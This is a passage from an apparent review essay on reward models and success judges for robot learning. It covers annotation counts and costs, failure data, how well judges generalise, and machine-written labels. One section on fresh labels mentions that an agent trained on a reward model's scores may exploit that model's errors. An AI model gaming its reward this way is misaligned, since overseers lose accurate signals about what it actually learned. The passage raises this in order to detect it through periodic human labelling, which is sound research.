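Training on artificial failures made a large difference overall, but none on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The failures in the rest of the test set were produced by the same procedure as those in training, so RoboReward had already learned to recognise that kind of failure. The human check confirmed that the scores were reasonable, but the failures were still artificial. The untrained 4B model had an error of 0.929 on RoboArena, so the training as a whole helped there, presumably mostly because it included 7,337 human-scored RoboArena examples.

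RoboReward's results in FailBench were only loosely related to how closely each source matched its training data. It scored 69% on RoboArena and 73% on simulated versions of a Google robot it had trained on. Its best score, 82%, was on RoboFAC's recordings, which were not in its training data and were the easiest source for the judges overall. It was near chance on five other sources. Two of these show types of robot that were in its training data, but they provide only the first and last images of each attempt, whereas RoboReward was trained on videos. The form of the evidence may therefore matter at least as much as the robot.

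The difficulty of the tasks explains less. Assembly lowered every model's score, so it can't account for RoboReward falling behind the others.

FailBench doesn't contradict the results of reinforcement learning with RoboReward, because Navasardyan and colleagues trained no robots, and Lee and colleagues did not try Gemini 3 Flash or the original Qwen3-VL as a reward on the real arm. The robot might have learned faster with a general model that made better yes-or-no judgements, or it might have done worse, because graded scores helped learning in simulation. Liang and colleagues' test of failure detection gives some support to the second possibility. Software looked for stalls and reversals in the frame-by-frame rewards, and the average F1 score was 0.81 for Robometer, 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

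### Real failures as the scarce label

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that good reward models for robots need "bad" data, meaning recordings of failed, clumsy and unsafe behaviour labelled with human judgements. They compared three reward models with RoboArena's human evaluators. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts the same way as the evaluators for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%.

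The models rewarded whatever looked like progress. In one recording, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl, but it knocked the lid into the bowl. All three models kept raising the reward. None had learned from many examples of a robot doing nearly everything right and then spoiling the result.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to the prompt of one of the models, which uses GPT-5 to score frames. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed an example of how the reward should change during a failure, which improved accuracy by about 10%. To get such examples, they had GPT-5 score the same pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the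 two attempts as a person had, so one human preference was enough to select a reward for every frame.

Failures are scarce in data sets mainly because researchers leave them out. Robots fail often, but imitation learning has no use for recordings of failures, so labs discard them or never publish them. Among FailBench's sources, failures made up about 7% of the eligible attempts (838 of 12,625) in a large collection of recordings of people steering robots, but 94% (493 of 524) in recordings of policies moving items between bins. Dangerous failures are harder to collect because someone has to let the robot cause damage.

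Vision-language models have already seen many accidents and failures on the web, but Tian and colleagues argue that those videos rarely show robots and don't come with judgements of how bad each mistake was. They answer the objection that cameras miss important information, such as grip force, by saying that people judge these attempts well without sensing the forces. That is convincing for a spilled cup of nuts but less so for a peg that is a millimetre short. Measuring the model's uncertainty is a proposed alternative to collecting failures, but if the model has seen only successes, researchers cannot find out how often it accepts a failure.

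The other studies support a weaker version of the argument. Real failures improved Robometer, but by less than earlier comparisons that didn't include them. The specialised judges in FailBench were trained on thousands of failures and still did badly elsewhere, so many failures from one lab, or made in one way, are not enough. Training data still seems to lack natural failures from many robots and tasks, each with a reliable human label.

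### Judges that learn from other judges

Lee and colleagues note that robot learning mostly gets its success signal from people who label episodes or from hand-written checks. Recent systems combine sources of this signal. *SIMA 2* uses programs, Gemini models and human raters. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) uses both outcome labels on robot episodes and a network that estimates how far the robot is from its goal.

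Chen (2026) went further in *RoboJev*, replacing some human labels with the verdicts of stronger models. RoboJev, released in October 2026, is an open judge with 27 billion parameters. About a fifth of its 52,598 training episodes came from videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled these episodes. Chen kept a label only if both models gave the same answer with at least 90% confidence, and dropped it if Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the video and given a different answer.

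On new recordings of a robot familiar from training, RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for the same model before robot training. On 459 recordings from other labs and robots, it had 78.2%, compared with 79.4% before robot training. Specialised training thus improved the judge only on the familiar robot, the same pattern as in FailBench, though RoboJev is a newer and larger model. Its probabilities were also less reliable on the recordings from elsewhere, with an average calibration error of 15 percentage points instead of 3, so an agent trained with them as rewards would learn from less accurate rewards.

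For one of the tests, a person watched 200 videos shared online and labelled whether the robot in each had succeeded. The person couldn't tell in 65 of them, so Chen left those out of the score. RoboJev judged 93.3% of the other 135 correctly, and the frontier models were within one or two videos of that score.

Nearly a third of the videos therefore had no usable label, and having more people watch them would probably not change that. Someone standing next to the robot might have seen the outcome, or a second camera might have recorded it. Labels from other models don't solve the problem either, because Chen's rule keeps only the videos on which the models are confident. It either discards the unclear videos or, if the models share a bias towards success, accepts them with the wrong label.

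## How many annotations are needed and what they cost

Every judge and reward model described so far depends on human labels at some point, even when other models write most of the labels. LOReL learned a reward for one desk from 6,000 sentences, while DeepMind's reward model for a simulated house learned from over five million marks. The table compares the main projects. A dagger (†) indicates a calculation from published figures, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

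| Project | What people provided | Episodes | Labels | Raters per episode | Recorded hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOReL, real robot | Descriptions | 3,000 | 6,000 | Up to 2 | – | Reward |
| DIAL | Descriptions | 2,800 | 5,600 | 2 | – | Policy |
| Language-Table, real robots | Descriptions | 414,798 clips | 414,798 | – | – | Policy |
| Playroom games | Instructions and play | 610,608 | About 610,000† | – | 9,300† | Policy |
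| Playhouse games | Instructions and play | 310,075 | About 1.2 million† | – | 25,800† | Policy |
| Playhouse feedback | Progress marks | 364,690 | 5,104,000 | 1.2 | 30,400† | Reward |
| Du and colleagues, household tasks | Success labels | 546,887 | At least 546,887† | 1 or more | 2,800† | Judge |
| Du and colleagues, gears | Success labels for six tasks | 101,789 | 610,734† | 1 or more | – | Judge |
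| Lee and colleagues, RoboArena part | Progress scores | 7,337 | 7,337 | – | – | Judge and reward |

(The 2,800 hours assume that all 1,421,111 household training clips lasted 211 frames at 30 frames a second.)

These projects had different aims and measured success differently, so the table can't show which kind of annotation teaches an agent most per label. It does show that evaluating agents can produce large sets of labels for training. The household judge was trained on labels that DeepMind had collected between September 2021 and April 2022, largely to evaluate its agents. RoboArena's scores also came from people comparing robot policies. If all of the 500 or more agents in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* went through the full test suite, annotators judged at least 800,000 recordings, which would have taken roughly 15,000 hours.

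### Hours and wages

The 364,690 episodes with progress marks lasted five minutes each, or about 30,400 hours in total. Each episode had one or two human players, so the play itself took between 30,400 and 60,800 person-hours.

Annotators then had to watch the recordings, which would take about 36,500 hours at normal speed if each episode were viewed once by each of its annotators (1.2 per episode). They could skip through the video, but *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* doesn't report how much time this saved. Skipping may not save time overall, because annotators also stop and go back. In the trial by Cao and colleagues, marking only the intervals in which a robot did badly took 1.4 minutes per minute of video.

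DeepMind paid its contractors by the hour but did not state the rate. The next table is based on an assumed cost of $10 to $30 an hour, including any fees to the labelling company.

| Viewing speed | Hours | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of playing time (assumed) | 9,100 | $91,000 | $274,000 |
| Playing time | 36,500 | $365,000 | $1.09 million |
| 1.4 times playing time | 51,100 | $511,000 | $1.53 million |

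Adding the hours of play brings the total to between $395,000 and $3.4 million, not counting engineers or computers. At the fastest viewing speed, people spent at least three times as long playing as annotating. In that case, better annotation software would save little, and annotating old recordings again would be cheap compared with making new ones.

Evaluation is much cheaper. The 183 hours of live testing for one agent would cost $1,800 to $5,500 at the same wages. The Standardised Test Suite takes less than a sixth of the hours, so it would cost at most about $300 to $900.

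Several projects published enough to work out a price for a single piece of annotation:

| Task | Time | Cost at $10–$30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one recording from the Standardised Test Suite | 1.1 minutes† | $0.19–$0.57 |
| Mark intervals as progressing, regressing or stagnant in one sample (Mao and colleagues) | 1.9 minutes† | $0.32–$0.96 |
| Mark the start and end of each subtask in one sample (Mao and colleagues) | 4.8 minutes† | $0.80–$2.40 |
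| Mark finished steps and bad intervals in one minute of video (Cao and colleagues) | 1.5 minutes | $0.25–$0.75 |
| Give numerical progress scores for one minute of video (Cao and colleagues) | 2.6 minutes | $0.43–$1.30 |

### The price of a machine judge

The cost of a machine judgement depends mainly on how many images the model receives, because developers charge by the token, a small unit of text or image. Lee and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini one frame per second when it checked their labels. At that rate, a one-minute clip uses 20,000 tokens if each frame takes 300 and the instructions and answer take another 2,000. At an assumed $0.30 to $3 per million tokens, judging the clip costs 0.6 to 6 cents. A person judging one recording from the test suite costs 19 to 57 cents, or about three to 95 times as much under these assumptions.

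Neither would be practical as the direct source of DeepMind's reward. Each update of the agent used 96 stretches of practice, each 50 steps long, and every step needed a reward, for a total of 4,800 rewards per update. After about 1,100 updates, the reward model had supplied more rewards than there were annotators' marks in the entire data set. For comparison, cloning kept improving the agent for about 700,000 updates.

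Large models are also slow. Du and colleagues list the expense of running them as an obstacle to judging success while an agent trains. Lee and colleagues used a chain of models to write and check labels, but considered it too slow and complicated to use during reinforcement learning. So they ran the chain once and trained a smaller judge on its output to score an attempt in a single pass.

For a single task on a real robot, though, direct human labels may be the best option. In Lee and colleagues' robot experiments, the best policies were trained on rewards from a person, with at least 86 episodes per task. Someone usually has to put the objects back between attempts anyway, and pressing a key for success adds a few seconds. RoboReward's training data includes 7,337 human-scored RoboArena recordings. The same number of labels, at 86 or more per task, would be enough to train robots directly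 on at most 85 tasks. A trained judge therefore makes most sense for a laboratory with many tasks, or with robots that practise unattended.

### An agent that describes nothing for itself

IMAGINE, the agent that chose and invented its own goals, learned from a program that described what it had done. A full run was about 96,000 episodes. If a person replaced the program and took 30 seconds per episode to look at the outcome and type one sentence, describing every episode would take about 800 hours. The table shows the total for different times per episode and different shares of episodes described.

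| Share of episodes described | Descriptions | 15 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96,000 | 400 hours | 800 hours | 1,600 hours |
| One in ten | 9,600 | 40 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| One in a hundred | 960 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

Describing a tenth of the episodes would take 9,600 descriptions and cost $1,600 at $20 an hour. IMAGINE learned well with that share, particularly when the feedback came early in training. Ten people could write the descriptions in one working day, but the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so it would have to stop regularly and wait for them.

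The annotations made in these hours contain less information than the program's complete lists of true sentences. To match those lists, people would have to check each episode against all 192 goals used in training. At two seconds per goal, this would take 6.4 minutes per episode, or 10,240 hours for a full run and 1,024 hours for a tenth of it.

A compromise, which also worked for IMAGINE, is for annotators to write one true sentence per episode and confirm that another is false. If confirming the false sentence takes five seconds, annotating all the episodes would take about 930 hours, and annotating a tenth of them would take 93. The lower figure assumes that an agent can learn with both fewer sentences per episode and fewer annotated episodes. It also assumes that people make no mistakes, whereas human raters in DeepMind's rooms were wrong about 10% of the time.

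The size of IMAGINE's world matters more than either assumption. Its 96,000 episodes amount to 500 for each of the 192 goals. The players in DeepMind's Playroom typed 320,144 different instructions and questions. If each one needed 500 episodes and every episode needed a 30-second description, describing them would take 1.3 million hours, or about 670 years for one person working full time. This must be a large overestimate, because many of those messages mean the same thing and agents can combine words they have learned separately. But whether human descriptions are affordable in a richer world will depend on how much agents can reuse what they learn from one goal on others, and an experiment with 256 short phrases can't establish how much that is.

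### More examples of known goals

Annotators have to provide examples of goals the agent already has, examples of new goals, and judgements of new behaviour as the policy changes, and the cost of each grows differently.

The best measurements of how the amount of data affects performance concern familiar goals, but they come from imitation learning. In the Playroom, agents' scores rose steadily with each doubling of the recorded games. No such curve exists for the reward model in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because DeepMind's team varied the size of the network but not the amount of feedback. They left the effect of the amount of data to further research. Du and colleagues likewise left to future work how data set size affects their judge's accuracy on new tasks.

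It is unknown whether five million marks were far more than the reward model needed. Retraining it on a half, a quarter and an eighth of the marks would answer this without new annotation. The result would also help smaller laboratories, which can now only guess how much of DeepMind's budget they would have to match.

RoboReward gives a rough indication of how many annotations are needed. Its smaller model's average error on RoboArena recordings fell by 14% after training on 7,337 human-scored examples and a large number of successful demonstrations. However, two data points are too few to show how error changes with the number of annotations, and the demonstrations may have contributed to the reduction.

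### New goals

People keep thinking of new things to ask for. One sign of this is the share of recorded sentences that are different from one another:

| Data set | Sentences | Different sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOReL, one desk | 6,000 | 1,699 | 28%† |
| Language-Table, eight blocks on a board | 414,798 | 119,959 | 29%† |
| Playroom, one room | About 610,000† | 320,144 | 52%† |
| Playhouse, several rooms | About 1.2 million† | 778,808 | 63%† |

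The share of new sentences is highest in the largest set, because the Playhouse had more rooms and let players choose their own tasks. In most collections of text, this share falls as the collection grows. Players can word the same goal in different ways, so these figures overstate the variety of goals, but there is no sign in them that players were running out of requests.

More labels for familiar goals do little to help a model judge new ones. Du and colleagues trained a judge on half a million labelled recordings, but it did only slightly better than chance on new tasks. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of variety more directly and found that their reward model's error on 50 unfamiliar tasks was 35% lower after training on 200 tasks than after training on 15. If each doubling of the number of training tasks cuts the error by the same proportion, that proportion is about 11%, and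 halving the error from its level at 200 tasks would take around 12,800 tasks. Two measurements can't establish that the trend is so regular. If it is, annotators should label fewer attempts at each task and spend the time on more tasks.

The figures for imitation are more encouraging. DeepMind's agent learned to handle a drum from less than twelve hours of recordings, or at most 144 five-minute episodes. Each recording takes two people, so at $10 to $30 per person per hour, teaching the agent to handle a new object would cost at most $240 to $720. This estimate assumes the agent already knows how to find, pick up and carry things.

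### Fresh labels for a changing policy

A reward model can go out of date when agents behave in new ways, even if nobody adds a new goal. This seems to depend on what produced the new behaviour. The household judge stayed accurate on new agents, but none of them had been trained to earn high scores from it.

Nobody has measured how quickly a reward model loses accuracy when an agent trains on its scores. In DeepMind's main experiment, the agent's reward from the model rose steadily throughout training, by about as much on held-out episodes as on training episodes. The agent therefore hadn't merely memorised its training episodes, but it could still have been exploiting errors in the reward model, because the same model scored the held-out episodes and would make the same errors there.

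Collecting human labels at regular intervals would detect this. Judging 400 recordings takes less than eight hours at the speed of the test suite's annotators, and is enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about five percentage points. Researchers could then plot the model's accuracy against the amount of training since the last round of annotation to find out how often to collect more labels.

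If all 121,000 episodes in DeepMind's two rounds of tower-building lasted five minutes, people spent about 10,000 hours giving instructions for a single kind of task. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 25 prompts for instructions and questions. Collecting as many episodes for each prompt would take three million episodes and 252,000 hours of play, eight times as much as the whole general data set. Some of that effort would overlap, because an agent that can stack objects has learned much of what it needs to put one on top of another, but two rounds on one task aren't enough to estimate the overlap.

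### Choosing what to ask about

The simplest way to save money is to avoid paying for labels that nobody will use. LOReL discarded 47% of its recordings after paying annotators to describe them, mostly because the annotators had written that the robot did nothing. Software that compared the first and last images might have screened out many of these recordings beforehand, though it could also remove useful ones, such as those in which the robot opens a drawer and closes it again.

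Records of when a supervisor takes over from an agent could help annotators choose which recordings to label first. In DeepMind's takeover games, the software logged when the second person took control. The team used these moments to find candidate scenarios for its test suite, because they were likely to show the agent failing. Zhai and colleagues came closest to measuring the benefit of selection, with gains up to three times as large, but their model chose recordings for imitation, not for human labelling.

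Collecting feedback early can also reduce the number of labels needed, as it did for IMAGINE, but that result doesn't transfer easily to DeepMind's agent. IMAGINE's partner always gave correct feedback and its world had few goals, so a reward model could learn most of what it needed early on. A reward model for an agent acting in a whole house would still need labels later, when the agent starts to behave in ways that annotators haven't judged.

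### Asking when the judge is unsure

If a judge model's confidence predicts its accuracy, a person could label only the clips where its confidence is low. Suppose the model labels 1,000 clips, with 90% accuracy on the 700 where its confidence is high and 60% on the other 300. It labels 810 clips correctly. If a person with 88% accuracy labels the 300 low-confidence clips instead, the total rises to 894. If the person labels 300 clips chosen at random, the total rises only to about 831.

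None of the projects in the table tested such a scheme, and it may help less in practice than expected. A judge's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar recordings, where human help would be most valuable. For example, the gap between RoboJev's stated confidence and its accuracy was five times as large on recordings from elsewhere as on those of a familiar robot. People may also find the same clips difficult. In Chen's test of RoboJev, a person couldn't judge nearly a third of the videos.

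Annotating only the uncertain clips also leaves the judge's confident mistakes uncorrected, 70 of them in the example above. These are the dangerous ones when the judge's scores are used as a reward, and Cabi and colleagues had an annotator correct such mistakes between rounds of training. A sensible budget would therefore include both uncertain clips and some of the clips that the judge rates highest, particularly those from the latest policy.

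### Checking labels written by a machine

Accepting or rejecting a proposed label is usually quicker than writing one. If a check takes *c* seconds and a share *p* of the proposals are correct, each correct label takes an average of *c*/*p* seconds. When DIAL's model captioned robot recordings, between 57% and 76% of its captions were correct, depending on how readily the system accepted them. If checking a caption takes ten seconds and writing one takes 30, getting a correct caption by checking would take 13 to 18 seconds. At those speeds, checking saves time as long as more than a third of the proposals are correct.

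The calculation doesn't account for which labels the checker rejects. A machine is most likely to mislabel near misses, such as a cup that stops just short of the shelf. If the checker can only reject a wrong label, those recordings are lost, although they are the most useful ones for training a reward model. Letting the checker correct the label takes longer but keeps the recording.

Lee and colleagues used accept-or-reject checking for their test set, which ended up as only about 5% of the 54,135 examples in the collection. For the training examples, they relied on automatic checks, apart from the human scores in RoboArena. At 1.1 minutes each, a person could have checked the remaining 37,735 training examples in about 720 hours, for $7,200 to $21,600. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this would have produced a better judge. The checking would cost a small fraction of what DeepMind's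 progress marks must have cost, and comparing judges trained with and without it would show how much it helps.
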